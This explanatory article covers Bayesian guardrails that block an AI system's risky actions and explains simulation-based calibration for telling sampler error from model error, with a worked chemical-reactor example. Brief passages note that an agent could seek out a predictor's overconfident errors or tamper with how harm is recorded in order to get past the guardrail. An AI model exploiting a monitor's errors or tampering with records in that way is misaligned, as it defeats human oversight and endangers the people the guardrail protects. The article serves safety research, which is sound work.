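# Simulation-based calibration and other tests of whether a Bayesian system's error lies in its sampler or in its model

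## In what ways can a Bayesian guardrail miss a danger?

A Bayesian guardrail is a rule that blocks an AI system's proposed action if the action looks too dangerous under plausible hypotheses about the world. It relies on Bayesian inference, a statistical method that starts with weights on competing hypotheses and uses data to revise them. The exact calculation is far too large to carry out for any realistic collection of hypotheses, so a trained neural network approximates it. The guardrail can miss a danger because the network approximates the calculation badly or because the calculation uses the wrong hypotheses. More training may fix a bad approximation, but it won't supply a missing hypothesis, which someone has to think of and add.

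Statisticians have several tests that help show whether an error lies in the sampler or in the model. The best known is simulation-based calibration, which runs the network on artificial data whose correct hypothesis is already known. Other tests compare the network's answers with exact solutions to small problems, or check the hypotheses against real observations. How much these tests can show depends on how the calculation goes wrong, as an example with three hypotheses illustrates.

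### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a reactor, and the engineers have three hypotheses about what is inside. Under A and B, the contents are stable, with slightly different chemistry. Under C, a contaminant has got in, and heating will probably cause an explosion. A hypothesis here is a complete account of how the data might arise. It assigns a probability to the instrument readings so far and a probability of harm to each action.

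The *prior* is the weight of a hypothesis before the data: here 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually observed: 0.05, 0.06 and 0.12. (Likelihoods need not add up to one, since each comes from a different hypothesis.) Prior times likelihood comes to 0.030, 0.018 and 0.012. The sum of those products, 0.06, is the *evidence*, and dividing each product by it gives the *posterior*, the weight of each hypothesis after the data. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$:

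$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

C fits the data best, so its weight has doubled, but it is still the least probable of the three hypotheses. A guardrail is meant for cases like this, where an improbable hypothesis predicts a terrible outcome.

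The *model* consists of the prior and the likelihood, and it includes the choice of which hypotheses get any weight. An AI system meant to reason about anything has to give weight to a very wide range of hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a design for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it, bases the prior on simplicity, so that if two theories fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is exponentially more probable. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to write down, so each extra bit halves the weight.

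The evidence is a sum over every hypothesis in the model. It is quick to compute for three hypotheses, but nobody can compute it for all computer programs of any length, and the exact posterior can't be computed without it. One way to avoid the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a long random walk through the hypotheses that eventually visits each in proportion to its posterior weight. The walk has to start again for every new data set. An *amortized sampler* does most of the computation in advance. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a neural network first trains on labelled simulations and then produces an approximate posterior for new data almost at once. Another form, the generative flow network, trains on a score such as prior times likelihood.

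### Three rules for blocking an action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares three rules for turning a posterior into a decision. Each uses a different estimate of an action's harm and rejects the action when that estimate exceeds a threshold, which will be 0.1 in the reactor example.

The *averaging rule* takes the mean harm over the posterior. For the reactor, the mean is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.191, and the rule blocks the action.

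The *cautious-hypothesis rule* selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm, and uses that hypothesis's harm figure as the estimate. The products are 0.005, 0.006 and 0.180, so the rule selects C, the estimate is 0.90, and the action is again blocked.

The *credible-set rule* takes the highest harm within a set of sufficiently probable hypotheses. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, which includes that hypothesis. A always stays, B stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and C stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.2/1 = 0.2. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.90. With $\alpha$ = 0.3, the set shrinks to A and B, the estimate falls to 0.02, and the plant heats the reactor. A guardrail can thus miss a danger because $\alpha$ is set too high, even when the model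 and computation are perfect.

The two more elaborate rules exist because an average can be lower than the true risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory and the others can outvote that member. If C is true, the real risk is 0.90, but the averaging rule estimates it at 0.191. The rule still blocks the action, but only because the threshold is low.

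For the cautious-hypothesis rule the guarantee is Proposition 3.3 of the paper. Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that there are at most countably many hypotheses, all of them distinct, and that the true hypothesis $h^*$ has a prior above zero. Then, with probability one, there is some number of observations $N$ after which the harm under $h^*$ never exceeds the harm under the hypothesis the rule picks. The proof is short. Under these conditions the posterior piles up on the truth, so from some point on $h^*$ has the largest posterior of all. Write $r_h$ for the harm under $h$ and $g$ for the hypothesis the rule picks. Then

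$$P(h^* \mid D)\, r_g \;\ge\; P(g \mid D)\, r_g \;\ge\; P(h^* \mid D)\, r_{h^*}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $h^*$ has the largest posterior, and the right-hand one because $g$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(h^* \mid D)$ gives the result. However, the proposition gives no value for $N$, so an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee has begun to apply. Also, an agent that picks its next action based on the last result does not generate independent data.

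Proposition 4.5, which covers the credible-set rule, drops the independence assumption. If $\alpha < \delta P(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true harm is no greater than the highest harm predicted by any hypothesis in the set, at every time and in every context at once. This guarantee is much stronger, but it requires a small $\alpha$. If C is true, with its prior of 0.1, and the operator will accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A small $\alpha$ lets many improbable hypotheses into the set, and the rule rejects an action if any one of them predicts too much harm. In Bengio and colleagues' simulated gambling task, the rule rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was very small. The operator also does not know $P(h^*)$, since that would mean knowing which hypothesis is true. Under a simplicity prior, a true hypothesis that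 takes 100 bits to write down could have a prior of the order of $10^{-30}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still.

Both propositions require the true hypothesis to have nonzero prior weight, and both apply only to the exact posterior. The paper lists the effect of approximation error as an open problem. A learned predictor will be imperfect, and it is unclear how to correct conservatively for its mistakes or how to stop an agent from learning to propose actions that exploit them. The credible-set rule is especially vulnerable because, according to the paper, its set of hypotheses is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

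### Splitting a miss in two

Let $r^*$ be the true probability of harm, $r_P$ the estimate a rule gives with the exact posterior, and $r_q$ the estimate it gives with the sampler's distribution in place of the posterior. The guardrail's underestimate then splits exactly:

$$r^* - r_q \;=\; (r^* - r_P) \;+\; (r_P - r_q)$$

The difference $r_P - r_q$ is the effect of *inference error*, the gap between the sampler's distribution and the model's exact posterior. The difference $r^* - r_P$ would remain even if the sampler were exact. Part of it may come from *model error*, a fault in the prior or the likelihood, and part from data that happen to be misleading.

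Now suppose C is true but the sampler never produces it. The sampler is otherwise accurate, so A and B keep their five-to-three ratio and get probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The average harm is then 0.625 × 0.01 + 0.375 × 0.02, or about 0.014, which is far below the threshold, so the action is allowed. The guardrail has underestimated the harm by 0.90 − 0.014 = 0.886. Of this, 0.709 is the gap between the true harm and the exact posterior's estimate, and 0.177 is the gap between that estimate and the sampler's.

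To assign a cause, one has to check which side of the threshold each estimate falls on under a given rule, so those figures alone don't show how much each error contributed to the miss. Four-fifths of the numerical gap lies on the exact posterior's side, but at 0.191 the exact posterior would still have blocked the action, so the sampler's error alone turned a block into a miss. The split also depends on the rule. Under the cautious-hypothesis rule, the exact estimate is 0.90 and the sampler's is 0.02, so the whole underestimate is inference error.

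The latest version of the Scientist AI proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), also separates errors in the exact posterior from errors in approximating it. It distinguishes the true distribution $P^*$, the exact posterior $P_n$ after $n$ observations, and the trained predictor $Q$. $P_n$ can be wrong because of a misspecified model, too little data or a bad prior, while limited computing power keeps $Q$ from matching $P_n$. An appendix reduces the safety argument to two requirements, that $Q$ approach $P_n$ and that a guardrail using $P_n$ itself be safe enough. The main theorem measures danger relative to $P_n$ and leaves open whether $P_n$ accounts for the relevant hazards.

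They also define the kind of sampler failure that matters most here. For a small number $\rho$, a query fails their test of "epistemic caution" when the predictor's probability is below $\rho/2$ while the exact posterior's is above $\rho$, or when the predictor's is above $1-\rho/2$ while the exact posterior's is below $1-\rho$. The reactor fails it at $\rho$ = 0.1, since 0.014 is below 0.05 and 0.191 is above 0.1. The 2026 paper proves that such queries become rare as training goes on, but the proof assumes that $Q$ converges to $P_n$ on the queries that arise in deployment. According to the paper, some overconfident answers may also remain after any finite amount of training. Even if the queries that produce them are rare, an agent that searches for them may find them.

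### What goes wrong inside each part

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks trained on simulated data to output Bayesian predictions directly. It splits their inference error, measured as excess loss over the exact answer, into optimization, estimation and approximation error. Optimization error comes from training that fails to find the best fit to the simulations, estimation error from having only finitely many simulations, and approximation error from the limits of what that kind of network can represent. More simulations should remove estimation error, and a richer class of networks reduces approximation error. It is reasonable to hope that more compute will fix inference error, but for large networks no theorem guarantees that optimization error falls with model size or longer training.

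For a guardrail, the kind of error matters more than its source. In the 2024 essay, Bengio distinguishes missing modes (probable hypotheses that the sampler overlooks), spurious modes (wrong hypotheses that it treats as plausible) and slightly inaccurate probabilities. Bengio regards missing modes as the serious danger because the obvious check, which is to generate a hypothesis, score it and correct the network's probability for it, rarely finds them. A network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability almost never generates it, so drawing a million more samples from the same network does not help. Bengio proposes drawing candidates from a second, more exploratory generator and making sure that they include theories already in the human literature.

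A spurious hypothesis that predicts no harm can make the guardrail miss a danger by lowering the average estimate. If such a hypothesis took up half of the sampler's probability in the reactor example, the estimate would drop from 0.191 to 0.096, and the guardrail would allow the action even though C was still among the draws. Bengio is less worried about spurious modes because a wrong hypothesis that predicts catastrophe only makes the guardrail more cautious, but that reasoning doesn't apply to harmless hypotheses.

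A model can be wrong simply because it omits the true hypothesis, and more data may not fix this. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the prior puts half its weight on a particular bias towards heads, half on an equal bias towards tails, and none on fairness. Each toss moves the logarithm of the posterior ratio one step up or down, so it follows a random walk. Over an endless run of tosses, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, even though it is computed exactly. The 2026 proposal rules out such cases by requiring the class to include at least one correct model, and argues that natural language, mathematics and computer code are expressive enough to make this plausible. That expressiveness does put a correct model in the class, but a simplicity prior may give it very little weight.

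Writers on amortized inference often use "misspecified" in a stricter sense than model error as the term is used here. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) calls a model misspecified when the distribution of real data differs from the distribution that the model generates, averaged over its prior. Read literally, this definition makes the reactor model misspecified even when C is true and in the prior, because data from C alone are distributed differently from a mixture of data from A, B and C. The propositions about guardrails require only that the truth have some weight in the prior. The same paper distinguishes misspecification from a *simulation gap*, which can arise under a correct model when a finite set of simulations fails to cover some of the data the model could produce.

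Model error can also cause inference error. An MCMC run that has converged returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. An amortized network lacks this assurance. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a software library for amortized inference, points out that when data differ from the training simulations, the network's output can drift away from the model's posterior until it no longer corresponds to any coherent Bayesian update. The split of $r^* - r_q$ remains arithmetically correct in such a case, but a large $r_P - r_q$ may then be due to model error, and only training the network longer on the same simulations would address the wrong problem.

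### When the data mislead

A Bayesian guardrail can miss a danger even when the prior includes the true hypothesis, every likelihood is right and the computation is exact, because data are random and sometimes favour a wrong hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues bound this effect in Proposition 4.2. For any $\delta$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

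The proof tracks the quantity $1/P(h^* \mid D)$ as data arrive. If the data come from $h^*$, this quantity does not rise in expectation from one observation to the next. Because it is also non-negative, Ville's inequality implies that its chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a $\delta$ chance of reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value, an investor could buy the share and expect a profit.

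How much protection this gives depends on the rule. Suppose C is true, with its prior of 0.1, and the harm figures stay fixed. The averaging rule blocks the action only if C's posterior is at least about 0.1. That is also C's prior, so even mildly unlucky data can defeat the rule, and the proposition gives no useful guarantee. The cautious-hypothesis rule is sure to pick C as long as C's posterior is above about 0.022, however A and B divide the rest. By the proposition, the chance that C's posterior ever falls that low is at most 22 per cent. The credible-set rule with $\alpha$ just under 0.005 keeps C in its set with probability at least 95 per cent.

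Later data do not always correct the effect of misleading data. To show that the bound is close to the best possible, the paper constructs a case with two hypotheses. The true one gives a particular first observation a probability of $\delta$, its rival gives it a probability of one, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If $\delta$ = 0.05 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, the misleading observation occurs one time in twenty. When it does, the posterior of the true hypothesis falls to about 0.0055 and stays there, since no later observation can distinguish the two.

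A related case arises from how harm is recorded in the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that harm has occurred, and a rival is only that the system has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two give the same probability to every observation, so their posterior ratio stays at its prior value. Their predictions first differ when the recording fails, perhaps because an agent has tampered with it, and the records then tend to favour the wrong hypothesis. A credible-set rule with small enough $\alpha$ would very probably still include both hypotheses before the first tampering. An average over the two would weight the correct hypothesis's warning only by its prior share.

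### Why the output alone cannot show the cause

An inference error and a model error can produce identical numbers in a guardrail. The sampler that never produces C gives 0.625 to A, 0.375 to B and an average harm of 0.014. If a different plant had a perfect sampler but its engineers never thought of contamination, its model would omit C, and the priors of A and B would rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplied by the likelihoods, these come to 0.0333 and 0.0200, which sum to 0.0533. Dividing by that sum gives an exact posterior of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, and the average harm is again 0.014.

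This is no accident of the figures. Let $S$ be any subset of the hypotheses with some posterior weight, and let a sampler be confined to $S$ but correct within it, so that it gives the hypotheses in $S$ their right proportions and everything else zero. Its distribution is

$$q(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h' \in S} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')} \quad \text{for } h \text{ in } S$$

Exact inference under the prior restricted to $S$ starts from $P(h)/P(S)$ instead of $P(h)$. The constant $P(S)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The resulting posterior is the same as the distribution from a sampler confined to $S$, so anything computed from the two is also the same, including the results of all three rules. If the sampler is confined to the same $S$ for every data set, the two distributions match on every data set, and collecting more output does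 not help tell them apart.

Real samplers rarely omit only C every time. They may drop different hypotheses for different data, or get the proportions wrong among those they keep. With a single data set, even these errors can't be distinguished from a different choice of prior. If the sampler gives a distribution $q$ over hypotheses with nonzero likelihood, dividing each probability by the likelihood and rescaling gives a prior under which $q$ is the exact posterior. The errors can show up only across several data sets, if this implied prior changes from one to the next. If a sampler always omits C and is otherwise exact, the implied prior stays the same, so comparing data sets never reveals the error.

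Telling the two plants apart therefore requires something besides the output, most directly C itself. Anyone who has C written down can look up its weight in the model's prior. A weight of 0.1 means that the sampler missed C, and a weight of zero means that the engineers left it out of the model. But the sampler will never draw C in either plant, so C has to come from another source.

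## How does simulation-based calibration test a sampler?

In simulation-based calibration (SBC), the tester draws a true hypothesis from the model's own prior, simulates data from it, runs the sampler on the data and checks where the true hypothesis ranks among the sampler's draws. In the reactor example, the prior produces C one time in ten, so C is regularly the true hypothesis even if the sampler never generates it. The tester has to repeat this many times, because a single round can easily make a faulty sampler look better than a correct one.

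### Why recovering one truth proves little

A simpler and very common check is to choose one hypothesis, simulate data from it and see whether the sampler recovers it. Suppose the engineers choose A, and the simulated readings happen to match those in the reactor example. The exact posterior gives A a probability of 0.5, while the sampler that never produces C gives A 0.625. The faulty sampler therefore seems to do better than exact inference.

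*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives a numerical example. An unknown quantity $\mu$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement of it has a normal error with variance 1. The true $\mu$ is 0 and the measurement is 2.1, which is unusual but plausible. The exact posterior is normal with mean 1.05 and variance 0.5. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.71 (the paper misprints it as 0.5), and the truth lies about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, outside the central 80 per cent interval. If a programmer sets both variances to 10 by mistake, the posterior mean is still 1.05, but the standard deviation rises to 2.24. The truth then falls well inside the interval, so the wrong program looks better than the right one on this data set.

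Dan Simpson, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a 2018 blog post about it, *You better check yo self before you wreck yo self*, that recovering parameters from simulated data "literally checks nothing". A reader replied that such runs catch plenty of bugs, and Simpson granted that they can reveal structural problems. Almost any test will catch a program that crashes or returns nonsense, but it is harder to catch one that runs smoothly and returns a plausible but wrong posterior.

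### Two earlier tests

A fair test of a sampler uses many true hypotheses, each appearing as often as the prior specifies. *Getting it right* (Geweke, 2004) generates pairs of hypothesis and data in two ways. One program draws a hypothesis from the prior and then draws data from that hypothesis. The other alternates between the sampler under test, which draws a hypothesis given the current data, and a simulator, which draws new data given the current hypothesis. If the sampler is correct, both programs produce the same joint distribution in the long run, so any quantity should have the same average under both. Geweke used this test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

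The second program can be slow, because each new hypothesis stays close to the data that led to it and each new data set stays close to the hypothesis. A failed test also gives no hint of where the bug is, as Princeton LIPS's *Testing MCMC code, part 2* points out.

Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, replaced Geweke's long alternating run with independent repetitions. In each repetition, they drew a true parameter value from the prior, simulated data from it, ran the software and computed the true value's *posterior quantile*, the share of posterior draws below it. If the software is correct and the parameter is continuous, this quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They converted each quantile $q$ to a normal score $\Phi^{-1}(q)$, the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction $q$ of the area to its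 left. The sum of the squared scores then follows a known distribution, which gives a p-value. On a small model, their test took about one minute and Geweke's took about four.

Cook and colleagues planted four bugs and detected all of them with only 20 replications of 5,000 draws each. Two were in the sampler's own code, such as a prior variance of 5 instead of 5². The other two were in the model description they gave to a ready-made sampler, which worked properly but computed the posterior of the wrong model. In one of these, they cubed a time variable that should have been squared. All four bugs produced extreme scores for the affected quantities, so the scores helped to show which part of the program to inspect, but not whether the error was in the algorithm or the coded model.

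The method assumes that the quantile is exact, which would take infinitely many draws. With 100 independent draws from a correct sampler, the true parameter value falls below or above all of them with probability 2/101. The estimated quantile is then exactly 0 or 1, and its normal score is infinite. Over 20 replications, this happens at least once about a third of the time with 100 draws, but less than 1 per cent of the time with 5,000, which helps explain why the original examples worked. Simpson recalls that the later project began when the group tried to use the 2006 method to compare models in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, with models in an older package, and kept getting bad results even for models they knew worked.

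### The algorithm and why ranks are uniform

Talts and colleagues replaced the quantile with a whole-number rank. The tester first chooses a *test quantity* $f$, a number computed from a hypothesis, such as the probability of harm from a given action under that hypothesis. Each replication then has four steps.

1. Draw a true hypothesis $h_0$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set $D$ from $h_0$.
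3. Give $D$ to the sampler and collect $L$ independent draws $h_1, \dots, h_L$.
4. Count how many of the draws have a lower value of $f$ than $h_0$ has. This count is the rank of the truth, from 0 to $L$.

The tester repeats these steps $N$ times and makes a histogram of the ranks. The theorem behind SBC is that if the sampler is exact and there are no ties, every rank from 0 to $L$ has the same probability, $1/(L+1)$.

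The proof uses the fact that the joint probability of a hypothesis and a data set can be written in two ways:

$$P(h_0)\,P(D \mid h_0) \;=\; P(D)\,P(h_0 \mid D)$$

The left-hand side describes steps 1 and 2. The right-hand side describes a procedure that produces each pair just as often, but picks the data $D$ first and then draws the truth $h_0$ from the exact posterior for those data. If the sampler is exact, $h_1, \dots, h_L$ are also draws from that posterior. All $L+1$ values are then independent draws from one distribution, so $h_0$ is equally likely to take any of the $L+1$ places in the order. This is true for every data set, so it is also true on average.

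The reactor example shows why the truth behaves like a posterior draw. In a million replications, the prior yields A about 600,000 times, B 300,000 times and C 100,000 times. The plant's actual readings have a likelihood of 0.05 under A, 0.06 under B and 0.12 under C, so they come up about 30,000 times from A, 18,000 times from B and 12,000 times from C. Among the 60,000 replications with these readings, the truth is A in 50 per cent, B in 30 per cent and C in 20 per cent. These percentages come from counting alone, and they match the posterior probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

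*Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains the same idea with a guessing game. If someone hides the true hypothesis among draws from a perfectly trained network, no strategy can pick it out more often than chance. Uniform ranks also mean that posterior intervals have the right coverage. According to Stan's manual, *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a 90 per cent interval will contain the true value with 90 per cent probability.

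The proof requires the truth and the draws to have the same distribution for each data set separately. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, distinguish this from a weaker property that Talts and colleagues used to motivate the method. The weaker property is that the posterior averaged over all simulated data sets equals the prior, and a sampler can have it and still be badly wrong. In the example with $\mu$, the exact posterior for a measurement $y$ has mean $y/2$. Suppose a sampler with a sign error uses $-y/2$ instead. Positive and negative measurements are equally common, so its draws averaged over all data sets still match the prior. SBC exposes the error because the truth and the draws usually fall on opposite sides of zero.

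### Ties and the omitted hypothesis

Hypotheses such as A, B and C produce ties, and the rule of counting only lower values then fails. Suppose the test quantity is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. Whenever the truth is A or B, no draw can have a lower value, so the rank is 0. Even an exact sampler would therefore give a rank of 0 at least 90 per cent of the time. Simpson's post states that the theorem also covers discrete quantities, but this holds only with an extra rule for ties.

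Modrák and colleagues give a rule for ranking the true value when some draws tie with it. The rank is the number of draws below the true value plus a whole number chosen at random from zero to the number of ties. Because this places the true value at random among the draws equal to it, the ranks of an exact sampler are uniform again, and the proof is unchanged.

If the sampler that never produces C is tested with nine draws, ranks go from 0 to 9, and each should come up 10 per cent of the time. In 90 per cent of replications the truth is A or B. The truth and all nine draws then have the value 0, and the truth is equally likely to take each of the ten ranks, which contributes 9 per cent to every rank. In the other 10 per cent the truth is C, which has the value 1, while every draw has the value 0, so the rank is 9. Rank 9 therefore comes up 9 + 10 = 19 per cent of the time, and each of the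 other ranks 9 per cent.

In 100 replications, about 10 truths would fall in the top rank with an exact sampler, with a standard deviation of 3, compared with about 19 with this one. A thousand replications would leave no reasonable doubt that this sampler is inexact. Ranking by probability of harm gives the same percentages, because C has the highest probability of the three and the sampler draws A and B in the correct proportion to each other.

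More generally, suppose a sampler omits a set of hypotheses with total prior weight $p$, is otherwise exact, and the test quantity puts the omitted ones on top. The top rank then has probability

$$\frac{1}{L+1} + p\,\frac{L}{L+1}$$

With 99 draws instead of nine, the top rank for the reactor would come up 10.9 per cent of the time, whereas a correct sampler would produce it 1 per cent of the time. That discrepancy would be much more obvious for the same number of simulations. But extra draws do not help if the truth is never C in any of the simulations. If C had a prior probability of one in a million, the tester would need about a million simulations to see it once.

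SBC can distinguish the two plants whose guardrails gave identical output. In the first plant, where only the sampler omits C, the top rank comes up 19 per cent of the time. In the second, the model omits C, so the simulator never draws it either, and every rank comes up 10 per cent of the time.

### Reading the histogram

The shape of a rank histogram often shows what is wrong with the draws. The table gives figures for a normal posterior and a large number of draws. With an exact sampler, 10 per cent of the true values would fall in the lowest tenth of ranks and 10 per cent in the highest tenth.

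| Shape | Fault | Example | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Draws too narrow | Half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 26% |
| Inverted U | Draws too wide | Twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Slope down to the right | Draws too high | Shifted up by one standard deviation | 39% | 1% |
| Slope up to the right | Draws too low | Shifted down by one standard deviation | 1% | 39% |

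If the sampler's draws are too high, the truth lies below most of them, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down to the right. For a guardrail that ranks hypotheses by harm, an upward slope is the dangerous one, because it means the sampler's hypotheses predict too little harm. A U shape is also a bad sign, because draws that are too narrow leave out extreme hypotheses at both ends.

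The program with both variances set to 10 looked good on one data set but fails this test. Its posterior is more than three times too wide, so only about one true value in 20,000 would fall in the outer fifth of the ranks, instead of the expected one in five.

Some unevenness in the histogram is due to chance, so Talts and colleagues draw a grey band that should contain 99 per cent of the bars if the ranks are uniform. With 100 draws per replication there are 101 possible ranks, so each is expected about 99 times in 10,000 replications, and the band runs from roughly 74 to 125. With fewer replications, they advise merging neighbouring ranks until each bar holds about 20 replications.

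### Correlated draws and cumulative plots

Tall spikes at the edges of the histogram can have a cause that has nothing to do with the accuracy of the sampler. The theorem needs independent draws, and Markov chain Monte Carlo moves step by step, so neighbouring draws are similar. A short run may spend all its time in one part of the posterior, and then the truth is above or below nearly all the draws. The usual remedy is *thinning*, which means keeping only every tenth draw, say, and discarding the rest. To decide how many to keep, Talts and colleagues use the *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would carry as much information:

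$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{samp}}}{1 + 2\sum_{m \ge 1} \rho_m}$$

Here $N_{\text{samp}}$ is the number of draws and $\rho_m$ is the correlation between draws that are $m$ steps apart. If 1,000 draws are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the tester keeps every tenth draw. If the chain is equivalent to fewer than $L$ independent draws, it has to run longer. Thinning by this rule leaves some correlation, but in the experiments it was enough to remove the spikes. If spikes remain after thinning, the chain is probably not exploring the posterior properly.

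Samplers that build each hypothesis from scratch, as most amortized networks do, give independent draws that need no thinning. *BayesFlow 2* points out that amortized networks also make SBC a routine check, because they remove the main practical objection to it, the amount of computation needed to analyse hundreds of simulated data sets.

The result of a histogram check can depend on the number of bars. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, plot the same sample of 250 values with 20 bars and with 50, and only the 50-bar plot has bars outside their 95 per cent intervals. They recommend plotting the *empirical cumulative distribution function*, the share of ranks at or below each value, minus the share expected under uniformity. An exact sampler gives a line that stays close to zero. For the sampler that omits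 C, 81 per cent of ranks are 8 or lower instead of 90 per cent, so the line falls steadily to −0.09 before it returns to zero at the top rank.

The band around a curve must account for all the curve's points together. If each point had its own 95 per cent interval, a correct sampler's curve would fall outside at least one interval far more than 5 per cent of the time. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore simulate many sets of uniform ranks and set the width of the intervals so that 95 per cent of the simulated curves stay inside at every point.

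### What SBC found in four experiments

Talts and colleagues tried the method on four problems, always with 100 posterior draws per data set. They used 10,000 replications for the first three and 1,000 for the last, which required more computation.

The first experiment, on a linear regression, used deliberately different priors in the simulator and the fitted model. The simulator drew the slope from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, while the fitted model assumed a standard deviation of 1. The histogram for the slope was clearly U-shaped. This would happen even with exact computation, because a posterior based on the narrow prior is too narrow for slopes drawn from the wide one, so a failed test does not prove that the algorithm is bad.

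The second experiment kept the model fixed and changed the computation. It used a well-known data set on test coaching in eight schools, where each school has its own effect $\theta_j$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. In the "centred" version, the Markov chain samples the effects directly. When $\tau$ is small, all the effects must lie very close to $\mu$, so the posterior narrows like a funnel and the chain has trouble entering the neck. In the "non-centred" version, the chain samples standardised effects $z_j$, with $\theta_j = \mu + \tau z_j$, which removes the funnel without changing the model.

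SBC showed a clear failure in the centred version and none in the non-centred version after thinning. Since the model was the same in both, the failure must come from the sampler. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether the draws of $\tau$ were too low or too high. A chain that can't reach small values of $\tau$ should give draws that are too high, which matches the caption.

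Stan's *examples of simulation based calibration* repeats the centred test with only 200 replications and 999 draws each. In this run $\mu$ and $\tau$ looked well calibrated but the effect of the first school failed badly, so a tester who had ranked only $\mu$ and $\tau$ would have passed the sampler.

The third experiment tested automatic differentiation variational inference, a fast approximation that uses optimisation to fit a simple distribution to the posterior and then draws from that distribution. It drastically underestimated the slope even on the simple linear regression. Stan's Markov chain sampler passed the test on the same model, so the error came from the approximation.

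The last experiment tested the integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA), which replaces parts of the posterior with normal curves. It used a map of HIV prevalence based on a 2003 survey of 400 areas in Kenya, and ranked the average prevalence in one region. With 1,000 replications, each of the 101 ranks should come up about ten times, and the grey band runs from about 3 to 19. Every bar stayed inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks, which means the estimates were slightly too high. Talts and colleagues still considered INLA a good approximation for Kenya, where prevalence was around 5.4 per cent. They thought it would be unsuitable for a similar survey in Australia, where prevalence was 0.1 per cent and most samples would contain no cases.

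### What a pass is worth

The Kenyan result shows that a sampler can fail SBC and still be useful. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) compares neural samplers and shows that the one with the best SBC result can be further from the exact posterior than one that fails. The test problem is to infer the strength of gravity $g$ and a drag coefficient $C_d$ from the time a feather takes to fall. The simulated feather turns at random in moving air, so computing the likelihood directly would require summing over every possible path, which is infeasible.

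Delaunoy trained four kinds of network on the same 10,000 simulations. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) learns the posterior, neural likelihood estimation (NLE) learns the likelihood, and neural ratio estimation (NRE) learns the ratio of likelihood to evidence. Neural posterior score estimation (NPSE) gradually turns random noise into posterior draws. Delaunoy then ran SBC on 1,000 simulated data sets, with 100 draws for each and the product $g \times C_d$ as the test quantity. The p-value is the probability of ranks at least as uneven as those observed if the sampler were exact.

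| Method | SBC p-value | Rejected at the 0.01 level? |
|---|---|---|
| NPE | 0.000033 | Yes |
| NRE | 0.22 | No |
| NLE | 0.0086 | Yes |
| NPSE | 0.0087 | Yes |

Delaunoy warns that the result does not make NRE trustworthy and shows only that the other three are not exact. A second measurement supports the warning. The closer a sampler is to the exact posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the higher the average log probability density it gives to the true values. This average was 1.55 for NPE and 0.897 for NRE, so NPE typically gave the true values almost twice as much density, although SBC rejected it most strongly of all.

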